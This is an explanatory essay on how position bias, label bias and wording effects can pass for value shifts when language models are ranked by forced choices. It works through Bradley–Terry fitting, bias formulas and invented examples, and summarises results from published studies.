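# How position and wording biases can look like value shifts in forced-choice tracking of language models

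## How values are tracked with forced choices

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get many requests that set one good thing against another, such as keeping a secret against preventing harm. The answer then favours one side. Researchers try to measure which sides a model favours, and they repeat the measurement when a developer releases a new version. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026), for instance, compared successive generations of models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, on up to eight undesirable traits. The newer generation scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons.

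Researchers usually call what such studies track "values", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. In *Utility Engineering*, whose method many later studies copy, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claim that value systems have emerged in large models in a meaningful sense. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) claim only that a model's choices look as if some ordering of preferences had produced them, a weaker claim that is enough for tracking.

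One way to measure values is to let the model write freely and then classify what it wrote. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) did this at many points during training. It put 550 questions on subjects such as immigration to each saved copy of a model, collected five answers to each question, and used GPT-4o to label the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. A forced-choice question makes the model pick one of two options, with no way to abstain or declare a tie. The answer is a single letter that a program can count, so no judge model is needed, but the model cannot directly express indifference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared forced choices with a format in which models could also reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

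For tracking purposes, a model's version includes its release name, its weights (the numbers that training sets), the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's question), the reasoning setting and the provider's set-up for serving the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a good reason to include the reasoning setting. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share passed three-quarters. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as that share grew.

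### From a list to choice rates

The procedure starts with a list of things to rank. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) ranks sixteen classes of value, including privacy, care and creativity, based on models' decisions in 3,000 dilemmas. Mazeika and colleagues use 500 short descriptions of states of the world, including "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and one of an asteroid strike.

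Their prompt introduces two options that "describe observations about the state of the world" and contains the question, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The two outcomes are labeled "Option A" and "Option B", and the last line tells the model to respond with only "A" or "B".

A single answer is weak evidence because a model samples its words from a probability distribution and can answer the same question differently the next time. For most experiments, Mazeika and colleagues asked each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.0, the default setting for sampling randomness. They also swapped the two outcomes so that each appeared as "Option A", and pooled the answers. The share of answers that pick x over y is the choice rate for that pair. If a model answers "A" every time in both orders, its pooled rate is 50 per cent, the rate expected from random answers.

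Some researchers measure choice rates without asking the same question repeatedly. A model computes a probability for every candidate word before it produces one. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) read choice rates directly from the probabilities of the first word of the answer. They turned reasoning off so that the first word was the choice itself.

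Cost limits how many pairs a study can query. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compared 144 scenarios, which gave 10,296 pairs and, at ten answers a pair, 102,960 calls to the model. Five hundred outcomes would give 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues query only some of them. They start with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and use the answers to fit utilities, numbers that place all the outcomes on one scale. They then look for pairs they haven't yet queried whose utilities are close together and whose outcomes have had few comparisons. They query a batch of these, refit the utilities, and repeat. This gave higher accuracy than random sampling with the same number of queries. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses the same approach with 12,500 comparisons among 500 concepts, which cover at most about a tenth of the possible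 pairs.

The selection rule concentrates on near-ties, pairs whose two options have almost the same utility. In these pairs, a habit such as favouring the letter "A" most easily decides the answer. The rule also chooses pairs using the utilities of the version under test, so two versions will answer different sets of questions unless researchers fix the pairs in advance. This violates an assumption of the usual statistical theory, which, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out, treats the choice of which objects to compare as independent of their utilities.

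### From choice rates to utilities

The commonest way to turn choice rates into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. It gives each item $i$ a utility $s_i$ and assumes that

$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ over } j)}{P(j \text{ over } i)} = s_i - s_j .$$

The left side is the log-odds of choosing $i$ over $j$: the probability of choosing $i$, divided by the probability of choosing $j$, on a logarithmic scale. The right side is the margin, the difference in utility between the two options. Solving for the probability gives

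$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i - s_j)}} ,$$

so a margin of 0 means a choice rate of 50 per cent, a margin of 1 means 73 per cent, and a margin of 3 means 95 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the utilities that make the observed choices most probable, on the assumption, which *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) states openly, that all the comparisons are independent of one another. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, rest on the same formula. According to a LessWrong post, *do llms have stable preferences*, Anthropic used Elo scores to rank pairwise choices in its system card for Claude 4.

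The formula uses only differences between utilities, so adding the same number to every utility changes nothing. Researchers therefore need a convention to set the zero point. Some make the utilities sum to zero. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which compares one model's utilities across deployment contexts, sets the outcome "no change" to zero in every context. This kind of anchor makes the numbers comparable, but if choices involving the anchor shift, every other item appears to move the opposite way.

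The Thurstonian model, which Mazeika and colleagues use, gives each item a normal distribution of utilities with its own mean and variance. For every choice, the model draws one utility from each item's distribution, and the item with the higher draw is chosen. The choice probability therefore follows the normal curve instead of the logistic one, and it depends on the two variances as well as the difference between the means.

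Either model will produce a ranking even from choices that have no consistent order, so researchers test the fit on pairs they held back. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) applied the Utility Engineering procedure to seven newer language models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities predicted the held-back choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and the lowest accuracy among the 28 fits was 0.889. These scores are high, but accuracy, at least as Mazeika and colleagues compute it, counts only which option wins more often, so a fit can score well and still get the choice rates badly wrong.

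Chawla and colleagues tested whether the choice rates fit a single scale. If every choice comes from one scale plus independent noise, and $i$ beats $j$ and $j$ beats $k$ at least half the time, then $i$ must beat $k$ at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), the choices broke this rule by more than sampling noise could explain in nearly every test. For example, when asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B selected a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly selected the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues interpret such cycles as a mixture of several consistent orderings. If they are right, a single fitted ranking is an average over that mixture, and it can change when the proportions change even if each ordering stays the same.

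### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher compares three values: privacy, care and creativity. The researcher collects 100 answers for each pair from an older and a newer version of a model, with half of the answers for each order of the two values.

| Pair | Older version | Log-odds | Newer version | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy over care | 55 of 100 | 0.20 | 45 of 100 | −0.20 |
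| Privacy over creativity | 83 of 100 | 1.59 | 80 of 100 | 1.39 |
| Care over creativity | 80 of 100 | 1.39 | 83 of 100 | 1.59 |

The first log-odds figure is ln(55/45) = 0.20, and the others are calculated the same way. In the older version, privacy is 0.20 above care, and care is 1.39 above creativity. These gaps add up to 1.59, which matches the direct comparison of privacy with creativity. Real choice rates seldom add up this neatly, and the fit then finds the utilities that best match all the comparisons. If the utilities must sum to zero, privacy gets 0.6, care 0.4 and creativity −1.0. In the newer version, care gets 0.6, privacy 0.4 and creativity −1.0, so the top two values have swapped places.

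Spearman's correlation, written $\rho$, is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of on the utilities, and it runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Without ties it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. Privacy and care each moved by one place, so $\rho = 1 - 12/24 = 0.5$.

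The fall in $\rho$ from 1 to 0.5 came from small changes in the choice rates, which moved by ten points in one close pair and by three in each of the other two. If an unchanged model chose between privacy and care at 50 per cent, two batches of 100 independent answers would differ by ten points or more about one time in six. The size of the fall also depends on the length of the list: among sixteen values, a swap of two neighbours would leave $\rho$ at 0.997. Pearson's correlation, which Mazeika and colleagues use to compare utilities from differently worded questions, is calculated from the utilities themselves and is 0.97 in the three-value example. Spearman's coefficient gives a swap of two neighbours in the ranking the same weight whether their utilities are nearly equal or far apart, so it makes small changes look larger than Pearson's does when a list is short and full of near-ties.

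### Why two rankings can differ

When two versions of a model give different rankings, the model's values may have changed, its response habits may have changed, or the difference may be due to chance. The fitted utilities do not separate these causes, because they are estimated from the choices alone and reflect whatever influenced those choices. Telling these causes apart is the central problem of tracking values by forced choice.

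Chance is the easiest of the three to measure. Researchers run the same version twice and measure how much the results differ, which Kaplan calls a null test. He notes that few studies of change between versions report one. The closest published equivalent he found was Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 across 2023, which reported that repeated runs of unchanged versions disagreed in 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of cases. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an equivalent test for rankings. It fits a Bradley–Terry ranking of films to each of five runs of one model and correlates the runs with Spearman's coefficient.

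Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using six sets of short stories for each model. They then asked the same model versions about the same stories with the two options in the opposite order. In 26 of the 30 sets, the ranking of moral principles, or the failure to form one, changed. In one of Grok's sets, the top principle of seven dropped to sixth. When the researchers averaged over both orders and all six sets, four of the five models showed a clear and nearly identical ranking, but for three of those four it matched no single set. Averaging over orders, as in Utility Engineering, can therefore make a ranking look much steadier than the underlying choices.

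A response habit that stayed constant would distort a comparison between model versions less than one that changed. Kaplan makes this argument about the AI judges that score free-form answers, saying that a judge's blind spots cancel out as long as they are the same before and after. A forced choice has no outside judge, and the response habits are the model's own, so an update can change them. They can also shift without any announced update. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), one component of a model's answering behaviour halved in seven weeks while the model identifier stayed the same.

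Survey researchers met the same difficulty with people long ago. In a split-ballot experiment, they divide a sample at random and give each half a different form of the questionnaire. They might ask one half whether the state should forbid something and the other half whether it should allow it, or ask both halves the same questions in opposite orders. Random division makes the halves alike, so a difference in answers too large to be chance must come from the form of the questionnaire. With a language model, researchers don't need two samples, because the same version can answer each form in a separate conversation with no memory of the other.

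Comparing groups that may really differ calls for a further condition, measurement invariance: the instrument must work alike in both groups before anyone compares their scores. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives William Meredith's definition of 1993. For a trait $\xi$, answers $X$ and a group $g$,

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y) ,$$

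which means that among respondents with the same level of the trait, the distribution of answers is the same whatever group they belong to. Human questionnaires can fail this condition badly when language models fill them in. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 result by Dorner and colleagues, in which three models tended to endorse both a statement and its opposite, an agreement bias worth up to 1.5 points on the scale.

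Applied to two versions of a model instead of two groups, the condition requires that versions with the same utilities produce the same choice rates. A version that has become more biased towards the first option violates it. Cross-cultural researchers disagree about how strictly to insist on the condition. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Christian Welzel, who created a widely used index of emancipative values, rejects strict invariance as a requirement, while Meuleman and colleagues answer that violations distort the conclusions. For tracking versions, the stricter position is more convincing, at least where a ranking contains near-ties, because a small change in response bias is then enough to reorder it.

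## Position and label bias, and why it is strongest between near-equal options

Response habits have the most influence when two options are nearly tied. Two of the most common are position bias, a tendency to choose the option listed first, or last, regardless of its content, and label bias, a tendency to choose a label such as "A" regardless of which option it marks. The standard prompt always lists "Option A" above "Option B", so a model that keeps answering "A" may be favouring either the label or the position, and its answers alone can't show which.

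Researchers who want one ranking from one version can often ignore the difference between position bias and label bias. Pooling both orders gives each outcome the letter "A" and the first slot equally often, so neither bias favours one outcome. The difference matters more when they compare versions, because an update may weaken one bias and leave the other unchanged. A team that switches its labels from letters to numbers between two rounds of testing could also remove a label bias without any change in the model.

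### Telling the slot from the label

To separate the two pulls, researchers vary the slot and the label independently, which gives four forms of each question instead of two. In this invented example, a model chooses between privacy and care:

| Form | Slot of privacy | Label of privacy | Choice rate for privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | A | 70% |
| 2 | second | B | 30% |
| 3 | first | B | 40% |
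| 4 | second | A | 60% |

The four rates average 50 per cent, so the model has no preference between the two values. It chooses privacy 55 per cent of the time on average when privacy comes first (forms 1 and 3) and 45 per cent when it comes second (forms 2 and 4), a position effect of 10 points. It chooses privacy 65 per cent of the time when privacy is labelled "A" (forms 1 and 4) and 35 per cent when it is labelled "B" (forms 2 and 3), a label effect of 30 points. A researcher who used only forms 1 and 2 would see a gap of 40 points, the sum of the two effects, and could not tell how much came from each.

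The two biases can also cancel out. If a model leans towards "A" by 30 points and towards the second slot by 30 points, privacy gets 50 per cent in both form 1 and form 2, and a researcher using only those forms would find no bias. Privacy would get 20 per cent in form 3 and 80 per cent in form 4.

Researchers first studied the problem on exam-style questions with several options and one right answer. *GYROval* describes experiments that Zheng and colleagues published in 2024. On 1,000 questions with evenly spread right answers, LLaMA-30B answered "A" 34.6 per cent of the time and "D" only 15.8 per cent, while GPT-3.5-Turbo favoured "C", at 32.3 per cent. To test whether the letters or the positions were responsible, Zheng and colleagues first shuffled the letters among the positions, which barely changed how uneven the answers were. Removing the letters and scoring the text of each option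 made the answers much more even. They measured unevenness as the standard deviation of a model's recall across the answer options, which is zero if the model finds the right answer equally often wherever it appears. Without letters, it fell from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 28.7 to 13.7 for Falcon-7B-Instruct.

Zheng and colleagues concluded that the letters matter more than the positions. But letters were not the whole cause for Falcon, since almost half of the unevenness remained after they were removed. In the same year, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering the options lowered models' performance by between 13 and 75 per cent. Reordering options under fixed letters changes each option's letter and position together, so this result doesn't show which was responsible. Either bias shows up as lost accuracy on an exam question, but a question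 about values has no right answer, so there the bias looks like a preference.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* makes this separation for much newer models. Models choose between two verdicts on a course of action in a moral dilemma. The paper uses a crossed design, which independently varies each verdict's label, the order of the verdicts, and whether the question asks about approving or opposing. The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, all with reasoning off, once with the labels "A" and "B" and once with "1" and "2". The scale runs from −1 to +1, and positive numbers mean a pull towards "A", "1" or the first slot.

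| Model | Label pull, A/B | Position pull, A/B | Label pull, 1/2 | Position pull, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.40 | −0.08 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.01 | −0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.06 | −0.04 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

Each number is the share of answers that went one way minus the share that went the other. Claude Opus 5's −0.32 means it chose "B" about 66 per cent of the time, even though each verdict appeared equally often under both letters. This preference disappeared when the options had numerals instead, so it came from the letters. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the last option about 61 per cent of the time under both sets of labels, which is a position bias. Zheng and colleagues' conclusion fits Opus 5 but not Sonnet 5. Each estimate uses at most 18 dilemmas, and the one for Sonnet 4.5 with letters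 uses only 11, so the entries close to zero may be noise.

Even the direction of a position bias can depend on the format. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning, leaned towards the last option in ordinary yes/no questions (−0.13) and towards the first when the labels were plus and minus signs (+0.13). A researcher who measures position bias with one set of labels therefore can't subtract it from answers that use another. Yes/no questions also add biases towards the words "yes" and "no" and towards the affirmative verdict.

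### How large the pulls are

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, looked for an order effect in 35 configurations of open-weight models, each a model with its fixed settings. They used 5,144 situations from four existing collections, ranging from everyday quarrels to conflicts over AI policy. Each model chose between two possible responses, once in each A/B order, at temperature zero. The measure was the share of answers that picked "A", minus one half. Only 18 configurations gave enough valid answers in all four collections, and in all 18 the measure differed significantly from zero after correction for multiple tests. Ten leaned towards "A" and eight away from it.

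The effects ranged from −0.114 to +0.157, with a median of +0.022. With thousands of choices for each configuration, even a small lean can be statistically significant, so the sizes are more informative than the count of 18 out of 18. The sizes are easy to underrate. At temperature zero a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, so a pair that the content settles produces one "A" and one "B" over the two orders and adds nothing to the measure. Only pairs in which the model picks the same letter in both orders affect it. If the model picks "A" both times in a share $a$ of all pairs and "B" both times in a share $b$, the measure equals $(a-b)/2$. A value of 0.157 thus means that $a$ exceeds $b$ by about 31 percentage points. A model that picked "A" both times in a fifth of its pairs and "B" both times in another fifth would score zero. Like any count of "A" answers, the measure doesn't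 separate a bias toward the letter from a bias toward its position.

*STONIC* averages over many pairs in which the model clearly prefers one response. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, picked options that were hard to tell apart. They had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B compare résumés for four professions and paint colours for a child's room. They sorted the options into four tiers of quality and checked that the models favoured each tier over the next one down. Within each tier they kept a pair of colours in which neither consistently won. At temperature zero, each model chose the same slot at least 98 per cent of the time within each tier of colours.

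With both colours and résumés, the models generally leaned towards the first option when the options were strong and towards the second when they were weak. For colours, GPT-4o-mini leaned towards the first option in the two best tiers and towards the second in the two worst. Claude 3 Haiku leaned towards the first only in the best tier, and Llama 3 8B did so in the best three. For résumés, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku leaned towards the first candidate only in the top tier, and Llama 3 8B did so in the top two. Yin and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model may compare options with an implicit reference point from its training, overrating options above it and underrating those below it. They concede that it's not clear how to extend this explanation to choices among three options, where GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku sometimes favoured the middle one.

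Résumé comparisons between a man and a woman show how much the slot matters next to gender bias, which is well studied. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini picked the woman 54.8 per cent of the time. It picked the candidate in its favoured slot 92.8 per cent of the time, close to the 93.6 per cent it reached when both candidates had the same gender. Claude 3 Haiku picked its favoured slot 84.3 per cent of the time when the genders differed and 87.6 per cent when they matched. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 72.3 and 89.2 per cent. The slot outweighed gender in all three models, although gender noticeably weakened the slot's effect in Llama. Individual names mattered too, with Claude 3 Haiku preferring "Christopher Taylor" to "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 trials. The résumés were of similar quality, so even small biases could affect the choice, and these effects would shrink if one résumé were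 much stronger.

This dependence on quality complicates value tracking. Lists like the one in *Utility Engineering* mix good outcomes with very bad ones. If a model leans towards the first of two good outcomes and the second of two bad ones, its average position bias over the list can be close to zero even though the bias is strong in each half. Bradley–Terry utilities can't reveal this because they capture only the difference between two outcomes, not whether both are good or both are bad.

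### Why the bias peaks near a tie

Yin and colleagues selected near-equal options because earlier studies had mostly found order effects between such options. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* provides a formula for this pattern. The formula requires a measure of the model's view that doesn't come from forced choices, so the paper uses ratings. In separate conversations, the model rates how acceptable each course of action is, under 24 combinations of scale, wording and direction. The stance $\theta$ is the average rating of one course minus the average rating of the other, with ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. It lies between −1 and +1, and 0 is a tie.

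The model then faces the same decision in two forms that differ in one response feature, such as which option comes first. The probability of choosing the course is

$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}} ,$$

where $p_+$ applies when the feature favours the course and $p_-$ when it works against it. The number $m$ is the susceptibility. It says how far the feature moves the point at which the model is undecided, in the same units as the stance. The number $s$ is the width of the switch from one answer to the other. A model with a small $s$ is decisive: its choice rate jumps from near 0 to near 100 per cent as the stance passes the tie. (This $s$ has nothing to do with the utilities $s_i$ in the Bradley–Terry formula.) The bias that a researcher observes is $p_+ - p_-$.

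The following table gives the bias for three invented models. All of them have a susceptibility of 0.2 and they differ only in $s$.

| Stance θ | Bias with s = 0.05 | Bias with s = 0.2 | Bias with s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

With $s = 0.2$ and a tie, the choice rate is 73 per cent in one form and 27 per cent in the other. At a stance of 0.8, the same push changes the rate only from 95 to 99 per cent. The push is as strong as before, but there is hardly any probability left for it to move. When $m$ is small the bias is approximately

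$$\frac{2m}{s}\,p(1-p) ,$$

where $p$ is the choice rate without the push. The product $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a tie and less than 0.05 once the choice rate reaches 95 per cent, so the bias there is about a fifth of its peak.

The same reasoning applies to the Bradley–Terry model. The margin takes the place of $\theta/s$, and the slot adds or subtracts a constant $m/s$ on the log-odds scale. Statisticians' order-effect models are based on this adjustment. With a constant of 0.5, a tied option (margin 0) wins 62 per cent of the time in the favoured slot and 38 per cent in the other. An option with a margin of 3 wins 97 per cent of the time in the favoured slot and 92 per cent in the other.

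Across the study's 23 configurations, the fitted $m$ ranked the configurations almost exactly as the average observed bias did, both for position and for the pull towards an answer word, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This is a consistency check, since both numbers come from the same answers. A harder test used ten new dilemmas for Claude Haiku 4.5. The fit from the earlier dilemmas predicted an average position bias of −0.37 and an average answer-word bias of −0.44, and the observed values were −0.32 and −0.49. The predictions for single dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and for position the average from the earlier dilemmas predicted the new average better than the formula did. The formula also assumes a single $m$ for all items, and the findings of Yin and colleagues about good and bad options cast doubt on that. It seems sound as an explanation of why bias peaks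 near a tie, but much less reliable for correcting an individual pair.

### Three ways to get a bias near zero

The average bias can be near zero because the model has little bias, because its choices are already too one-sided for a bias to change them much, or because the bias cannot be detected with the items used. The fits in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* include a case of each.

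GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had a fitted $m$ of −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09. Because 17 of its 18 dilemmas were near a tie for the model, a pull of any size would have shown, so the model is robust to that feature. The same configuration did have another response bias, a verdict attachment of +0.22, which is a preference for giving the affirmative verdict that remains after word, label and position are balanced.

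Gemini 3 Flash showed equally little bias on average, but only three of its dilemmas were near a tie. Its other choices were so one-sided that even a fairly strong bias would not have changed them. The fit showed two large offsets in opposite directions, one towards the word "no" ($m/s = -1.2$) and one towards the first option (+0.4).

Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had an $s$ of 0.03. With a switch that narrow, a pull shows up only in dilemmas whose stance is close to zero, so the 18 dilemmas give only a rough estimate of the size of $m$. Repeating the same questions more times would not help, because the set has no questions close enough to this model's ties.

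All of these models answered at temperature 1, yet $s$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 across the panel, so decisiveness is not the same as sampling temperature. Temperature does affect the measured bias, however. At temperature zero the more probable answer always wins, so the slot fully determines the answer for any pair whose stance is smaller than $m$ and has no effect on the other pairs. This explains how Yin and colleagues could find the same slot winning at least 98 per cent of the time.

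### Whether "always A" means indifference

Mazeika and colleagues interpret the same pattern more favourably. In the pairs where GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no firm preference across both orders, GPT-4o often favoured the letter "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". They hypothesise that a model with no preference, when it has to answer "A" or "B", settles on one letter as a placeholder. On this account, the habit is evidence of indifference, and the pooled rate of 50 per cent correctly records a tie.

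The researchers offer two pieces of evidence. First, across a wide range of models, utilities predicted held-out choices markedly better when they pooled answers from both orders of the options. Second, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It took the money in both orders when the sum rose to $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum fell to $1,000. The researchers infer that GPT-4o has a sensible preference about money and cars and answers "A" to indicate that the two are about equal.

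On a rival account, the position itself has utility. Being listed as "Option A" would add to an option's appeal, and a researcher could estimate how many dollars that is worth. In the GPT-4o example, it would be worth more than the difference in value between $3,000 and the car, but less than the difference at either of the other two sums.

Neither piece of evidence distinguishes between the accounts. Pooling both orders largely cancels the slot's contribution whatever caused it, so the utilities should fit better under either account. The car example also fits both. When $s$ is very small, the formula predicts that the model always chooses by slot for stances between $-m$ and $+m$, and that the slot has no effect outside this band. A model that regarded every stance inside the band as a tie, and marked ties with "A", would give exactly the same answers. To tell the accounts apart, researchers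 need evidence beyond the choices made in one format at one temperature.

One such test varies the temperature. Yin and colleagues call a preference fragile if the order decides the choice at temperature 0 but one option wins more than half the time at temperature 1 when both orders are pooled. In their illustration, option $a$ has a utility of 5, option $b$ has 5.1, and the first slot adds 0.2. At temperature 0, whichever option comes first wins, so each wins 50 per cent of the time when the orders are pooled. If temperature 1 adds uniform random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction to the difference in utility, $b$ wins 87.5 per cent of the time when it comes first and 37.5 per cent when it comes second. Its pooled rate is then 62.5 per cent, which shows the preference for $b$.

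Eight of the twelve colour pairs showed a significant preference at temperature 1, three of them with a $p$-value below one in a million, although all twelve had followed the slot at temperature zero. Chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result in twelve tests. In those eight pairs, the slot was overriding a preference at temperature zero, which is inconsistent with the indifference account. The other four are compatible with true indifference, but also with a preference too weak to detect in 100 answers per pair. It is reasonable to call a lean of 60 to 40 indifference, but a ranking of values consists partly of such leans, so treating them as ties changes the ranking.

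Ratings provide another test of whether position bias only breaks ties, because they come from questions without two competing options. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, the position pull for Claude Haiku 4.5, expressed as $m/s$, was 0.68 and 0.91 in size on the two sets of dilemmas. Even at 0.68, an option that the model's ratings predict it would choose two times in three has an even chance of being chosen in the unfavoured slot and about an 80 per cent chance in the favoured one. If position bias only broke ties, it should not change a two-to-one preference.

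The simple version of the rival account, in which a slot has one fixed utility, also has trouble. Such a slot would pull in the same direction for good options and bad ones, which did not happen in the experiments by Yin and colleagues. The labels are a problem for both accounts. Claude Opus 5's lean towards "B" vanished when numerals replaced the letters, and no lean towards a numeral or slot replaced it. If the slot had a fixed utility, the lean should have stayed. If the model used "B" as an all-purpose marker for ties, it would presumably have switched to "1" or "2", though Mazeika and colleagues allow that an indifferent model might alternate at random instead.

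The evidence favours a bias that acts on every pair but becomes visible when the margin is small. Its strength depends on the labels and on the quality of the options. Some of the pairs it decides are ties. Mazeika and colleagues are right that "always A" on a near-tie does not show that a model lacks preferences elsewhere, and right to average over orders. Their stronger claim, that the habit is a learned way of expressing neutrality, would need a different experiment. This could offer the model a third answer, "equal", and test whether the model uses it on the pairs where it used to say "A" and leaves its other choices unchanged.

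### What a change in measured bias can mean

If bias depends on the margin, a change in measured bias between two versions of a model doesn't necessarily mean that its susceptibility changed. Suppose $m$ and $s$ both stay at 0.2 while training moves the model's stance on some question from 0.05 to 0.5. The bias falls from 0.46 to 0.15. A researcher who tracked only the bias would report that the new version resists position effects better, when it is exactly as susceptible as before and has only formed a firmer view. If the stance moved towards zero instead, the researcher would report that the bias had worsened.

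In the table of invented models, making a model more decisive by reducing $s$ from 0.2 to 0.05 lowers the bias at a stance of 0.4 from 0.22 to 0.02 and raises it at a tie from 0.46 to 0.96. Whether the average goes up or down depends on how many near-ties the list contains. Decisiveness can also change in real models. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, $s$ halved in the open-weight control model when it deliberated before answering, so changing only the reasoning setting can change the measured bias. The choice of pairs also matters, because a procedure that seeks out each version's near-ties, like the one in *Utility Engineering*, will record more bias than one that samples pairs at random from the same model.

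The same caution applies to Mazeika and colleagues' finding that order effects become rarer as models get larger, which they attribute to larger models holding firmer preferences. Under the formula, that explanation is sufficient, because wider margins or a smaller $s$ would make order effects rarer even if $m$ did not shrink. In that case, large models would still follow the letter or position on the remaining near-ties, as GPT-4o did with "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with "B".

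## Wording, question direction and context

Showing every pair in both orders cancels position bias, but not the effect of an option's wording, which moves with the option. It also doesn't cancel the effects of the question's direction ("Do you approve?" or "Do you oppose?") or the surrounding text, because both stay the same in either order.

The Bradley–Terry formula can include both kinds of effect. Suppose the favoured slot adds $c$ to the log-odds, and the chosen wording adds $f_i$ to the appeal of option $i$ and $f_j$ to that of option $j$. When $i$ is in the favoured slot,

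$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ over } j)}{P(j \text{ over } i)} = (s_i + f_i) - (s_j + f_j) + c ,$$

and when $j$ is there, the last term is $-c$. Averaging the two log-odds cancels $c$ and leaves $f_i$ and $f_j$ in place. The fit then gives $s_i + f_i$ as the utility of option $i$, and repeating the same question cannot split that sum.

In this invented example, a model rates keeping a patient's diagnosis private and telling the family as equally good. Listing an option first adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing it, and describing the private option unflatteringly subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds of choosing that option.

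| Wording of the private option | Choice rate when first | Choice rate when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep the diagnosis confidential" | 62% | 38% | 50% |
| "Hide the diagnosis from the family" | 50% | 27% | 38% |

A researcher who used only the second wording would conclude, after careful counterbalancing, that the model ranks care above privacy.

### The wording of the options

A framing effect is a change in choices caused by wording that leaves the decision the same. In the best-known case, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to pick between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When told that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, but when told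 that 400 people would die under it, which is the same result, 22 per cent did.

Mazeika and colleagues cite this work as a reason to record choice rates instead of single answers. But their main procedure varies the framing only by changing the order of the options. By the formula above, this leaves the wording's contribution in place, so the resulting utilities are specific to the words used to describe the outcomes. They tested other wordings in separate robustness checks.

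The story around an option can also make it more or less appealing. Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, measured how much a model's choice depends on the story. ("Authority Stack" is Lee's name for a model's layered priorities among values, kinds of evidence and sources.) Lee gave eight models pairs of values from the ten in Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, such as security, universalism and hedonism, along with a professional field, a severity level and a deadline. Each model wrote a dilemma to fit these conditions and then chose A or B. It did this five times for each set of conditions, with a new story each time, at temperature zero.

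All five choices agreed in 57.4 to 69.2 per cent of the groups, depending on the model. When Lee gave a subset of the prompts to the same models three to four weeks later, 91.7 to 98.6 per cent of the answers were unchanged. Lee concludes that the models are nearly deterministic for a given prompt but sensitive to the story.

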